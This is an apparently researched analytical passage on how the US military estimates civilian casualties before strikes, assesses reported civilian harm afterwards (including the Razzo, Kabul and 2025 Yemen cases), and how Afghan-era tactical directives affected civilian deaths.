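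The population density usually comes from a table for the country or region. It gives separate figures for day, night and special events for each type of building, such as apartment blocks, schools and restaurants. A planner can lower the estimate by waiting until an office has emptied, though people may have returned to the flats next door by then. If analysts have better information about a particular building, they should use that instead. Israel has reportedly used mobile-phone data to estimate how many people remain in an area.

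The analyst repeats the calculation for each building and adds up the results. The analyst then adds any casualties that specialists predict from chemicals or flooding, and any people the enemy has forced to stay as human shields. The 2009 edition excludes voluntary shields because American policy treats them as taking part in the fighting. Finally, the analyst rounds the total up to a whole number.

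This total includes the injured, so it is not strictly a forecast of deaths, although officials and journalists often discuss it as one. It is also no more reliable than its weakest input. If families fleeing a battle have moved in with relatives and doubled the number of people in the building, the expected casualties in the invented case rise to 20, but the worksheet still shows 10 unless someone has noticed the newcomers.

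### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list several limits of the method. It assumes that the weapon will work and that the crew will release it as planned. It omits passers-by whose presence nobody could predict with reasonable certainty, such as a family driving past. The tables are based on rolling ground and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs warn in the 2015 edition that on flat, open ground a weapon's effects can reach significantly further than the published radius. The method also largely omits debris thrown by the blast because specialists had not measured it, although it had proved a serious hazard in combat.

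A less obvious gap is that the estimate can leave out people just outside the hazard area, whose risk is lower but not zero. If fifty people are standing a little beyond the edge and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound, an average of 2.5 people would be seriously wounded or killed, yet the worksheet can show no casualties. These figures are invented and describe an extreme case. The tables are also somewhat cautious, because specialists round the radii up and use the least accurate guidance system available for each guided warhead.

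A casualty estimate also reflects little of the damage to services civilians depend on. The 2015 edition counts civilian power lines as protected objects, but a strike still gets a low rating if planners cannot keep a bomb's effects away from a line and nothing else civilian is at risk. The method therefore does not measure the kind of slow harm that followed the 1991 attacks on Iraq's electrical system.

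Explosives stored at the target can do far more damage than the bomb itself. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State vehicle-bomb factory in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq, and the explosives inside detonated and devastated the surrounding district. Some 70 or more people died, many of them civilians. In January 2025, an independent commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former Dutch justice minister, criticised the Dutch for relying too heavily on their coalition partners' information about the target and its surroundings.

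In their December 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs exclude secondary explosions from the estimate because, they say, nobody can consistently measure or predict them. They leave commanders to keep the additional risk in mind. The 2009 list of exclusions does not mention such explosions, but the exclusion could have been added in the 2012 edition, before the Hawija strike, so the dates do not show that Hawija prompted it. The exclusion matters most for buildings full of explosives, like the factory at Hawija, because an analyst can follow every step correctly and still leave the greatest danger out of the estimate. Even without an exact forecast, planners could search for residents over a much wider area or decide not to bomb the building.

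When pilots and ground controllers have little time, they make a shortened estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They are not normally allowed to use the detailed Level 4 analysis, though someone in the approval chain should be a certified analyst. Margulies writes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that certain American targeting units claimed self-defence too often, and so avoided the rules for planned strikes, including the fuller estimate.

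### When the target itself is a mistake

The worksheet counts civilians near a military target, but it counts people inside the target only if the place also has a civilian use or the enemy is holding people there. This makes sense if the target was identified correctly, but the estimate will leave out civilians inside a place that was mistaken for a military target.

Suppose a drone crew is following a car with three people in it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that all three are civilians. If the missile would kill everyone in the car, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. But if the road is otherwise empty, the collateral damage estimate is zero. Across 100 such strikes, the expected total would be 60 civilian deaths, while the estimates would add up to zero.

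These numbers are invented, but the gap they illustrate is large. In both public editions, the Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The method therefore treats the more common problem as a yes-or-no judgement and produces a number only for the less common one. In the 2009 edition, the first of the analyst's five questions was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", where PID means positive identification. By 2015 the question was whether identification had been established. According to the summary of changes, establishing it is not primarily the estimating analyst's job.

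Planners have good reason to keep identification separate from the casualty estimate. If they multiplied their doubt by the number of people in the car, a commander might accept 0.6 expected deaths, when the right response to a 20 per cent doubt may be to keep watching. But they could still report the doubt beside the estimate. The 2009 edition already takes a similar approach to nearby chemical plants. Even if a plant should be safe from the planned strike, specialists model what would happen if the bomb hit it by mistake, and the commander sees the result as a note outside the total. Planners could add a similar note on who would die if the identification were wrong.

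Such a note would depend on people admitting their doubts, which is difficult once they have settled on an explanation. Margulies notes that the Air Force inspector general found confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, in the 2021 Kabul strike. He also describes a gap in the law. A commander may rely on the information reasonably available and cannot reinvestigate everyone an intelligence agency has named as a militant leader. A preventable mistake by the agency can therefore kill civilians without the commander breaking the law.

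### Cut-off values

The non-combatant cut-off value is the estimated number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from higher in the chain of command. Under the 2009 edition, that approval had to come from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the authority. The secretary and the president normally set the value for an operation, but the Joint Chiefs allow regional commanders to set their own if Washington has not.

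Thresholds for expected civilian deaths have varied widely. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve strikes that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In the campaign against Islamic State, press reports in 2016 put the limit for some strikes as high as ten deaths. The Obama administration's "near certainty" standard of 2013 amounted to a limit close to zero. Reported Israeli thresholds in Gaza have been much higher for some targets. The law of proportionality did not change between the American campaigns. The differences reflect how much political damage civilian deaths would do, how urgent each war seemed, and how far leaders trusted their commanders.

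A cut-off value is meant to refer difficult decisions to more senior officers, but it can also act as an allowance for casualties. Suppose the value is 10, and a team can choose between a strike tonight with an estimate of nine casualties and a strike tomorrow with an estimate of three. The same officer can approve either because both estimates are below the value. The cut-off gives the team no reason to wait, though the legal duty to take feasible precautions may still require it. The method's wording adds to the problem because it labels a Level 5 estimate at or below the cut-off "low", even if the estimate is nine or ten people.

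The threshold also applies to each strike separately. Ten strikes with an estimate of nine casualties each would produce 90 expected casualties, and none would be referred to a higher authority. The threshold is also the same for a senior commander and a lone sentry, although nine casualties might be excessive for the sentry. Referral does not guarantee restraint either. In 2003 commanders reportedly submitted more than fifty strikes above the threshold, then 30, and Rumsfeld approved all of them.

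The United States removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. The old system had already been somewhat flexible, and Lloyd Austin was known for giving field commanders leeway when the value kept them from approving a strike. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and later ran the Washington office of Human Rights Watch, told the newspaper that a cut-off value or something like it is still necessary. She argued that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss, before they enter a new theatre of war, which civilian casualties are acceptable.

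Her argument is compatible with the criticism that officers come to treat the number as an allowance. A threshold does less harm if officers must also justify the casualties below it and keep a running total. Removing the number stops officers from using it as permission, but commands still have to decide how many casualties they will tolerate, and a less explicit decision is harder for Congress or the public to question.

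### How accurate the estimates are

The method draws on weapons tests, computer models and observations from combat. The tests provide good evidence about how far a warhead throws fragments, but not about how many people are in a particular house. The Joint Chiefs write that there is no precise way to predict who will be present, and that nobody should treat the method's result as an expected "casualty count". Commanders nevertheless compared that result with a cut-off value to decide who could approve a strike.

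According to Defense Daily, the Defense Department says its estimation process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. This statement does not include the average error or how often strikes expected to kill no civilians killed some.

The training standards also do more to make the estimates consistent than to show that they are correct. Under the 2009 edition, a student analyst must learn to estimate casualties to within 10 per cent of the instructor's approved answer. The Joint Chiefs now teach the qualification course in five days, or about 40 hours. Two well-trained analysts using the same photographs and population table should reach similar totals, but if the table is wrong for a town full of displaced families, both totals will be wrong by a similar amount.

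Just Security notes that Human Rights Watch once called the method the military's best means of minimising civilian casualties. This can be true even if the forecasts are poor, because an analyst who finds a clinic inside the hazard area and moves the aim point helps the patients regardless of the casualty estimate. The steps that alter an attack rely mostly on measurements of weapons, which specialists can test, while the casualty estimate relies on knowledge of people's movements, which is much harder to check. There is therefore better reason to trust the method for comparing two ways of attacking a building than for predicting how many people will die.

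The estimate can be too high or too low. It may exaggerate the danger to known neighbours, because it uses cautious radii and assigns a share of 1 to every building that touches the inner zone, but it omits unknown neighbours and misidentified targets altogether. Defense Daily reported an argument that correcting the model would help commanders as well as civilians. A correction would let commanders carry out strikes they now avoid needlessly if the model systematically predicts too many casualties, and would fix the underestimate if it predicts too few.

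To find out which error is more common, the military would have to compare the estimate for each strike with a reliable count of the civilians killed and injured. It would have to include strikes for which the estimate was zero and nobody complained, because leaving them out would hide casualties that the method missed entirely.

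## How civilian deaths are established after a strike

Testing a forecast of civilian deaths requires finding out who died. The American military does this through a civilian harm assessment, which normally begins only when somebody reports that a strike may have hurt civilians. The report may come from a pilot who saw a car appear just before impact, from a journalist, or from a relative of someone killed. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), the instruction that standardised the process, requires each regional command to keep a team to receive and follow up such reports.

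### From a bombed house to a payment

Khan and Gopal (2017) followed one case through almost every stage in *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation. The case predates the 2023 instruction, but the stages were much the same. On the night of 20 September 2015, the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul. The airstrike killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew, and shattered his hip. The coalition posted a video of the strike online with a caption describing the houses as a car-bomb factory.

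To begin an assessment, staff need a date, a time, a place, and some indication that people were hurt and that American forces may have been responsible. If details are missing, staff should ask the source for them when feasible. In Razzo's case, the coalition looked into the strike because a relative who taught at Yale wrote about it in the New York Times.

In the initial review that follows, staff search the military's records for an operation close enough in place and time to explain the reported harm. If they find none, they may recommend closing the case. Many reports end at this stage. According to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), US Africa Command closed five reports in 2024, four of them because it could not match them to any American attack. Such a rejection may be correct, since other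 forces also bomb in the region, but it is reliable only if the strike log is complete and accurate.

If staff find a match, a unit that took no part in the strike carries out the assessment, and a commander approves the result. The coalition finished this step for the Razzo houses within six weeks, on 30 October 2015. It judged the report "credible", its term at the time for more likely than not, and its staff recommended a full investigation. Nobody told Razzo, and the coalition left the four deaths out of its public tally. A spokesman later attributed the omission to an administrative oversight.

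Razzo, meanwhile, was trying to prove that the strike had happened. In February 2016 he took a nine-page dossier with satellite images to the American embassy in Baghdad. A consular officer believed him and passed the case on, but a military lawyer replied that there was no way to prove American involvement. When Khan and Gopal asked the coalition that November, a press officer told them the log had no entry for 20 September 2015, though that was the date on the coalition's video.

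A commander can order a formal investigation if an assessment leaves questions open or someone may have committed misconduct. An American general did so for the Razzo strike only after the journalists presented their evidence. The coalition first wrote to Razzo in February 2017, seventeen months after the strike. In March an Army lawyer apologised and offered him $15,000. Razzo, who had put his family's material losses and medical bills at $535,000, refused. He also wanted a document stating that his family had not belonged to Islamic State, because being suspected of membership was dangerous in Iraq.

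American law does not require condolence payments, and the Pentagon regards them as neither compensation nor an admission of wrongdoing. Under the 2023 instruction, commanders decide whether to respond, and they may acknowledge harm or offer help before an assessment is complete.

### The standard of proof

The Department of Defense assesses whether civilian harm "more likely than not" resulted from an American operation, a standard far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. When information is limited, a report meets this standard if there is reason to believe that a strike hurt civilians and the other information does not give greater reason to believe the opposite. Staff do not need imagery to accept a report. If they cannot settle on a number of casualties, they may give a range or only its upper end. Accepting a report does not mean that anyone broke the law.

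RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, reviewed the Pentagon's procedures at Congress's request in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022). It concluded that the standard for finding a report credible was higher in practice than the Pentagon had stated, and that assessments made soon after a strike focused on the intended target. An analyst confirming that a building collapsed may not look for civilians harmed nearby.

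The 2023 instruction also tells staff to stop describing reports as "credible" or "non-credible" in public, and to use "information" instead of "allegations". The older terms could make a family seem dishonest when the military had only failed to find a matching strike.

### How outsiders count

Airwars, a London-based organisation, counts civilian deaths largely from a distance. Its researchers collect local news, social media posts, accounts from other organisations and the military's statements, compare them, and grade each incident by how well the sources support it. By October 2017 Airwars estimated that coalition strikes had killed up to 3,000 civilians in Iraq, about six times the number the coalition had accepted.

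Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued that year that such reports vastly inflated the toll. He wrote that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not make the detailed assessments that the coalition could. Outsiders do lack the aircraft's video, the intercepted calls and the strike log. Local sources may also count a fighter as a civilian or blame the wrong air force.

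Remote monitoring can miss deaths too. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, thought the group might be significantly undercounting deaths in Iraq, where local reporting was weak. In the town of Qaiyara, Khan and Gopal found a family who had lost two children, aged eight and five, when a strike brought down the staircase they were sheltering under. No public database had recorded the deaths.

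Reporters on the ground can find people whom nobody has listed. They can also look for weapons in the rubble and ask neighbours whether fighters used the house. But they usually arrive months later, when memories have faded, and witnesses may have reasons to hide a relative's part in the fighting. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who ran the air war from Qatar, told the two journalists that an accurate account would need both aerial observation and interviews on the ground.

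### Three tests of the official count

Khan and Gopal combined site visits with the coalition's strike records. They chose three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held: the centres of two towns and a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They visited every site there that they could identify as the target of an air strike, 103 in all, and checked accounts against bomb fragments, satellite images and local officials. They then gave the coordinates to American analysts in Qatar, who compared them with the strike log. The analysts classed a site as a probable coalition strike if the log recorded a strike within 50 metres.

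Thirty sites passed this test. At six of them, the strikes had killed at least 21 civilians. When the journalists widened the distance to 600 metres to allow for errors in the log, the sample grew to 65 strikes, and 15 of these had killed at least 54 civilians in total. On either measure, about one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition reported that 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157, so the rate the journalists found was 31 times as high.

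That ratio may be too high, because the sample came entirely from settlements, while the coalition's total also covered strikes on open country, where fewer civilians live. The sample was also small. Even if its thirty strikes had been drawn at random from all coalition strikes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 per cent. But the bottom of that range is still some fifteen times the official rate, and the sample left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most people. A local comparison avoids part of the problem. The journalists counted 43 civilian deaths from 40 air strikes in the centre of Qaiyara, some of which the Iraqi air force may have carried out. The coalition had acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force none.

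About a third of the deadly strikes in the sample seemed to have hit civilians near a real Islamic State target. In about half, the journalists could find no such target nearby. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) reported that the coalition had still not responded publicly three weeks after the journalists published their findings.

Four years later the New York Times obtained the military's own files. WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* describes more than 1,300 Pentagon casualty reports covering Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. Azmat Khan, who led the investigation, found one case in which the military had visited the site of a strike and two in which it had interviewed survivors or witnesses. The military had attributed 4 per cent of its cases to misidentification, but at the many sites Khan visited herself,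 it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022) examined the coalition's 2017 campaign to take the Syrian city from Islamic State. The researchers compared military records with outside data and interviewed people involved. The coalition had acknowledged fewer than 200 civilian deaths in the city, while outside estimates ranged from several hundred to about 1,600. RAND did not carry out a new household survey, so the study documents this gap but does not establish how many civilians died.

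### The Kabul strike

After the US strike in Kabul in August 2021, reporters reached the site quickly and the military later examined its own conduct. On 26 August, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport during the US evacuation. Commanders expected another attack, and their intelligence pointed to a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

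On the morning of 29 August, surveillance teams saw a white Corolla stop at a compound they associated with Islamic State, and they followed it for about eight hours with as many as six drones. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. New York Times reporters later reconstructed his day from interviews and his office's security camera footage. He had apparently stopped at his director's home to collect a laptop, and he drove colleagues around the city as usual. In the afternoon he filled plastic containers with water to take home because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped, but the surveillance teams thought he was loading explosives.

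When Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his family's house, children came out to meet him. The drone crew fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport and had no indication of civilian casualties. It said "significant secondary explosions" showed that the car had held a large quantity of explosives. Later that day it acknowledged reports of civilian deaths. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless described the strike as "righteous". Nine days later the New York Times published its account of Ahmadi's day and reported that weapons experts had found no sign of a second large blast. On 17 September Central Command's commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted the strike was a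 mistake. The second flash had probably come from a gas tank near the car.

The Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, reported in November. He blamed confirmation bias, mistakes in carrying out the strike, and poor communication between the teams involved. The strike team believed the courtyard was empty, but the video showed a child there about two minutes before launch. He thought an observer could easily have missed the child in real time. He recommended measures against confirmation bias, such as having someone in the room challenge the identification, along with better information sharing and a review of how crews check for civilians. The Pentagon did not punish anyone for the strike.

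Records that the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit and published in 2023 show that analysts noted possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. Within three hours, they had assessed that it had killed at least three children. Milley praised the strike three days later. The military changed its public account only after reporters had visited the house and seen the office video.

### Why the same errors recur

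An assessment often reuses the evidence that led to the strike. If a crew mistakes a family for fighters, a reviewer who watches the same video and reads the same intelligence summary will also take them for fighters. Watching the video more carefully will not always correct the mistake, because the missing fact may be something the video can't show, such as what someone said indoors or why a man was carrying a container.

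Overhead video makes people small and hides their faces. In one of the files Khan obtained, a crew in Ramadi in 2015 saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. A review after the strike found that the object was a child. Overhead video also doesn't show people indoors, so a crew may record no civilian casualties only because nobody came out of the wrecked house.

The presumption about adult men is harder to measure. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of fighting age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent, though officials denied that this was their policy. In Somalia, Africa Command first accepted that an air strike near El Burr on 1 April 2018 had killed a woman and a child. It added a teenage boy only in 2025, after civil society groups sent more information and staff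 re-examined the footage and held new interviews. One case cannot establish a general practice, but a woman or a small child is easier to recognise as a civilian from the air than a 16-year-old boy.

The log can also be wrong, although Captain Chris Umphres, who assessed casualty reports at the base in Qatar, told Khan and Gopal that the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons had landed. His colleagues thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's water plant because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, but the journalists found a coalition video of a direct hit. In another case, the log contained only one of several strikes made within an hour. If staff look only for strikes within 50 metres, errors like these lead them to reject true reports. The 2023 instruction calls for "appropriately sized" search windows but doesn't specify a distance.

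Site visits would correct many of these errors, though the military has good reasons for not visiting every site. Its investigators could not safely walk through Mosul while Islamic State held the city. But access often improves, and the journalists reached their sites after the front line had moved. The Pentagon has since used site visits and witness interviews to examine a January 2018 operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq. It now accepts that the operation killed eight civilians and injured 14.

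### The Yemen strikes of 2025

The Pentagon disclosed that finding in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), which reached Congress in August 2026. Most of the deaths the Pentagon acknowledged came from the spring 2025 campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. It concluded that three strikes that April had more likely than not killed 153 civilians and injured 243.

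The strike on the Ras Isa oil port killed 80 civilians, mostly port workers according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). For another strike, on a migrant detention centre in Saada, the department's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The two largest strikes therefore killed either 148 or 127 civilians, and the total for all three is either 153 or 132. Most news outlets repeated the higher figure, though *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians last year* (Turan, 2026) gives the Saada toll as 47 while its total of 153 assumes 68.

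The department said openly that nobody had visited the sites or interviewed witnesses, because the Houthis held the territory, and that staff had relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. This evidence was enough to meet the standard of proof, which suggests that commands can accept reports from places they cannot reach. The published entries give no cause for the deaths, although finding causes is one purpose of an assessment. The department judged condolence payments "not appropriate" in all three cases and did not explain why.

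Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military. Airwars and the military used different evidence but reached almost the same numbers. Airwars counted at least 84 deaths at the port, where the official count is 80, and three or four in a smaller strike in Sanaa, where the official count is five. They differ much more over the whole campaign, in which Airwars found at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. The department has accepted about a tenth of those incidents, but that tenth accounts for 59 to 68 per cent of the deaths. Most of the remaining gap is therefore in smaller strikes, 15 of which the department was still assessing in February 2026.

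The acknowledgement took sixteen months. At the time of the port strike, Central Command said that it had acted to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue and had not intended to harm the people of Yemen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US military claims legal compliance amid unlawful killings* (2026) calls for investigations of the port and Saada attacks as possible war crimes. The department's assessments do not address whether the attacks were war crimes.

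### Faster assessments

Software could shorten such delays. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes a prototype AI assistant that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed while the department was cutting the staff who do this work. The centre gave its civilian harm data to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used. The centre reported that in one Army exercise the assistant cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent.

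It is unclear whether these were assessments of harm after a strike. The centre wrote that the tool helps staff analyse "civilian environment data" during operations, which sounds more like describing who lives in an area and what they depend on. The centre gave no accuracy figure, and an exercise cannot show how the assistant would handle a real allegation with a wrong date and a misspelt village name.

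A similar tool could still help after strikes. It could search posts in several languages, match reports of the same event, and compare each report with every logged strike within a kilometre instead of 50 metres. These tasks take up much of the staff's time. But faster reading would not have found the unlogged strike in Qaiyara or shown what was in Ahmadi's containers. If the tool summarised the original intelligence first, it might strengthen the reviewer's belief that the target was genuine. It would also need good records to search, and The Intercept reports that the Pentagon stopped work on the central database meant to hold them.

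### What undercounting does to claims of safety

CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives official totals of civilian deaths, which fell from nearly 500 in 2017 to two in 2024. Much of the decline must be real, because the United States dropped far fewer bombs. But the totals also depend on how many deaths the military detects, and later assessments can raise them, as the Al Baghdadi finding did eight years after the event.

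The share of civilian deaths that the military misses varies, so its figures can make one weapon look safer than another when it is not. If the share were constant, the figures would be too low but could still be used to compare weapons. Suppose two systems each kill civilians in 20 of every 100 strikes. One operates in a city that reporters can visit, where reviewers detect half of those strikes. The other operates in closed territory, where they detect a tenth. Per 100 strikes, the official record will show ten harmful strikes for the first system and two for the second, so the second will look five times safer.

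A record showing no civilian deaths can also be misleading. If a system kills civilians in five of its first 100 strikes, and reviewers have a one-in-five chance of detecting each case, they have about a one-in-three chance of missing all five. These figures are hypothetical, but the gap Khan and Gopal found between the rate in their sample and the official rate suggests that a one-in-five chance of detection may be too high.

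The problem is greater for a learned targeting system, because its developers may use past strikes as examples of targets. Misidentified targets are the cases most likely to remain in the records as successes. A system trained on the coalition's strike videos in 2015 would have learned to classify the Razzo family's houses as a car-bomb factory.

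## What harm reviews changed, and what has been undone

The purpose of a civilian harm review is to prevent further civilian deaths by comparing many incidents, working out what they have in common, changing a rule or a training course, and checking whether fewer civilians die. Establishing that a particular strike killed civilians is not enough to prevent the next one. The fullest public example of a review comes from Afghanistan, although the military had very little data there at first.

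### Finding a pattern in poor data

The United Nations attributed 629 civilian deaths in 2007 to Afghan government and foreign forces, according to *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross. In September 2008 Human Rights Watch reported that few of the civilians killed from the air had died in planned strikes. Most had died in unplanned strikes, when aircraft rushed to help troops under fire and there was time for only a shortened estimate of civilian harm.

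The US Air Force did its own analysis of civilian harm from air strikes in June 2009, partly because airmen were irritated by an American general in Kabul. He had said that more ground troops would reduce the need for air strikes, and they took this as blaming them for civilian deaths. Sewall recounts that the analysts found the military had never systematically collected information on civilian deaths, so they asked Human Rights Watch for its records. They matched 25 incidents to 64 American air strikes between January 2006 and July 2008, and calculated that at worst about 0.9 per cent of strikes had harmed civilians. They had no records for special operations forces or the ground forces' helicopter gunships, and Sewall considers the data too thin for an accurate rate.

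The analysts also compared types of strike, which was more useful. Attacks on buildings harmed civilians much more often than other attacks, presumably because crews could not see who was inside.

### The tactical directives

Commanders of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, limited the use of force through tactical directives, which they usually tightened after a disaster. In August 2008 an American air strike on the village of Azizabad killed 90 civilians, according to the UN. American officers at first admitted to a handful of civilian deaths and later to 33. General David McKiernan, ISAF's commander, revised his directive in September and again in December, and US Central Command ordered faster reporting and investigation of such incidents.

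In May 2009 an American B-1 bomber attacked buildings in the Afghan village of Granai after a long firefight. The military's review estimated that at least 26 civilians had died, while Afghanistan's human rights commission counted 86. The reviewers found that nobody directing the later strikes had been able to tell whether civilians were in the buildings. That July General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan, allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under a few conditions, which remain classified. Troops could still call for a bomb in self-defence if they had no other way to counter the threat.

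The exception for self-defence soon proved a weak point. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz wanted to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. To get the aircraft, he falsely reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy. The bombs killed dozens of civilians who had come to collect fuel. In October ISAF issued an order covering requests for air support and the term "troops in contact".

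The directives also did little to keep forces from mistaking civilians for fighters away from buildings. In February 2010, in Uruzgan province, a Predator drone crew watched three vehicles for hours and reported that the passengers were fighters. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which the restriction on bombing houses did not cover, and killed as many as 23 civilians.

The Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010 was broader, examining how units prepared for operations, planned them, used force, assessed the results, responded to victims' families and learned from mistakes. Sewall initiated and directed it, working with the military analyst Larry Lewis and a small team that included serving and retired officers. One of its main recommendations was "tactical patience", or taking more time to confirm a threat when the situation allowed. The Army's lessons-learned centre published a handbook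 on preventing civilian casualties in 2012. The study has circulated outside the military in redacted form, which makes its statistics hard to check.

In August 2010 General David Petraeus, who had replaced McChrystal, required the commander approving a strike to first determine that no civilians were present, with exceptions when troops were at risk. He also barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval, because some had applied the earlier directive more strictly than McChrystal had written it.

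### Deaths from air strikes before and after

The UN's annual reports attributed 552 civilian deaths to air strikes in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, a fall of 69 per cent in two years. The 2008 figure includes 90 deaths at Azizabad, but without them the fall is still 63 per cent. Deaths then rose to 187 in 2011 and fell to 126 in 2012.

These deaths fell while the war was growing. The number of American troops roughly tripled between the start of 2009 and late 2010. The Air Force analysts had found that air strikes and civilian deaths both increased with ground operations, so on past experience the troop surge should have led to more civilian deaths. Bombing also increased. According to the American air command for the region, its aircraft released about 4,200 weapons over Afghanistan in 2009 and about 5,100 in 2010. Using the UN's figures for deaths, civilian deaths per hundred weapons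 fell from between eight and nine to between three and four. The two sets of figures do not cover exactly the same aircraft, but that could not easily explain such a large change.

The directives' share of the improvement is harder to determine. Commanders applied them to the whole country, so there was no comparable area without them. Over the same period, more surveillance aircraft arrived, troops gained experience, and insurgents relied increasingly on roadside bombs, which air strikes do little to counter. Given the size and timing of the fall, the directives probably helped, but this evidence does not show how much any one rule contributed.

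### Civilian deaths and later attacks

McChrystal justified his restrictions largely on military grounds. He warned that troops who won a firefight could still set back the war effort if they alienated the population. In 2010, researchers Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested this idea using ISAF's records of civilian casualties and insurgent attacks.

Places with heavy fighting have both more civilian deaths and more attacks, so the researchers matched districts that had followed similar trends in violence, then compared those where ISAF had just harmed civilians with those where it had not. In an average-sized district, a typical incident led to about six additional attacks over the next six weeks. The researchers interpreted this gradual, local increase as revenge, with angry relatives and neighbours becoming easier to recruit. They found no sign that news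 of incidents raised violence elsewhere.

They did not find the same long-term effect in Iraq. In a later study there, Condra and Shapiro found that attacks rose in the week after coalition forces killed civilians, except in areas of mixed sect. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks tended to fall, perhaps because residents gave the coalition more information. The response to civilian deaths therefore seems to depend on whom residents already support and on what limits the insurgents' ability to attack.

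Jason Lyall, a political scientist, compared places in Afghanistan that aircraft had bombed with similar places that they had not. He found that insurgent attacks increased for at least 90 days after a strike, whether or not it had harmed civilians. In his view, insurgents attacked to show that the bombing had not weakened them. If he is right, a strike that harms no civilians may still provoke more attacks, and the military gain comes mainly from striking less often. McChrystal's directive would have helped whether insurgents were responding to civilian harm or to the bombing itself, since it made some strikes less likely, but a more accurate weapon would help only if they were responding to civilian harm.

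### Whether the rules endangered soldiers

Many soldiers and their families believed the directives were getting Americans killed. The complaint was common enough by June 2010 that Petraeus told senators at his confirmation hearing he would look at the rules on air strikes. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from a little over 300 in 2009 to about 500 in 2010.

But troop numbers grew by a similar proportion, so the risk to each soldier changed much less than total deaths did. Roadside bombs also caused more than half of the deaths, and a restriction on bombing houses has little effect on those. Sewall, who also did field research in Afghanistan, holds that protecting civilians need not endanger troops, and the overall figures are consistent with that view.

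Despite those figures, the directive could still have harmed particular patrols. Critics often cite an ambush in the Ganjgal valley in September 2009, in which Afghan troops and their American advisers repeatedly asked for artillery and air support and did not get it in time. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds. Army investigators blamed negligent leadership in the battalion's command post, where senior officers were absent and others failed to grasp what was happening. That finding does not rule out the directive as a factor, because nervous officers may refuse a request that the rules would have allowed. Petraeus addressed this problem by banning additional restrictions while keeping the protection for civilians.

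### Restraint without guided weapons

The African Union's force in Somalia faced a similar problem with much simpler weapons. When the armed group al-Shabaab fired mortars at its troops in Mogadishu, they fired back with artillery and mortars, often into crowded districts the gunners could not see. In 2011 the force adopted a policy that limited such fire in populated areas. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an American advocacy group, and Roger Lane, a retired British general, wrote the policy after assessing the force's operations together. The group also planned a unit to track civilian casualties, and the UN Security Council supported the unit in resolutions from 2012 onwards.

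The Somali case shows that a force can adopt tighter limits without buying better weapons. It is much less clear whether the limits saved lives, because Somalia has no annual count for those years comparable to the UN's in Afghanistan. *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* gives a favourable account of the policy but draws heavily on the work of the group that helped write the policy. As in Afghanistan, a rule about one kind of weapon did not prevent misidentification. In 2016 the force apologised after soldiers at a roadblock mistook four civilians for al-Shabaab fighters and killed them.

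### The 2022 action plan

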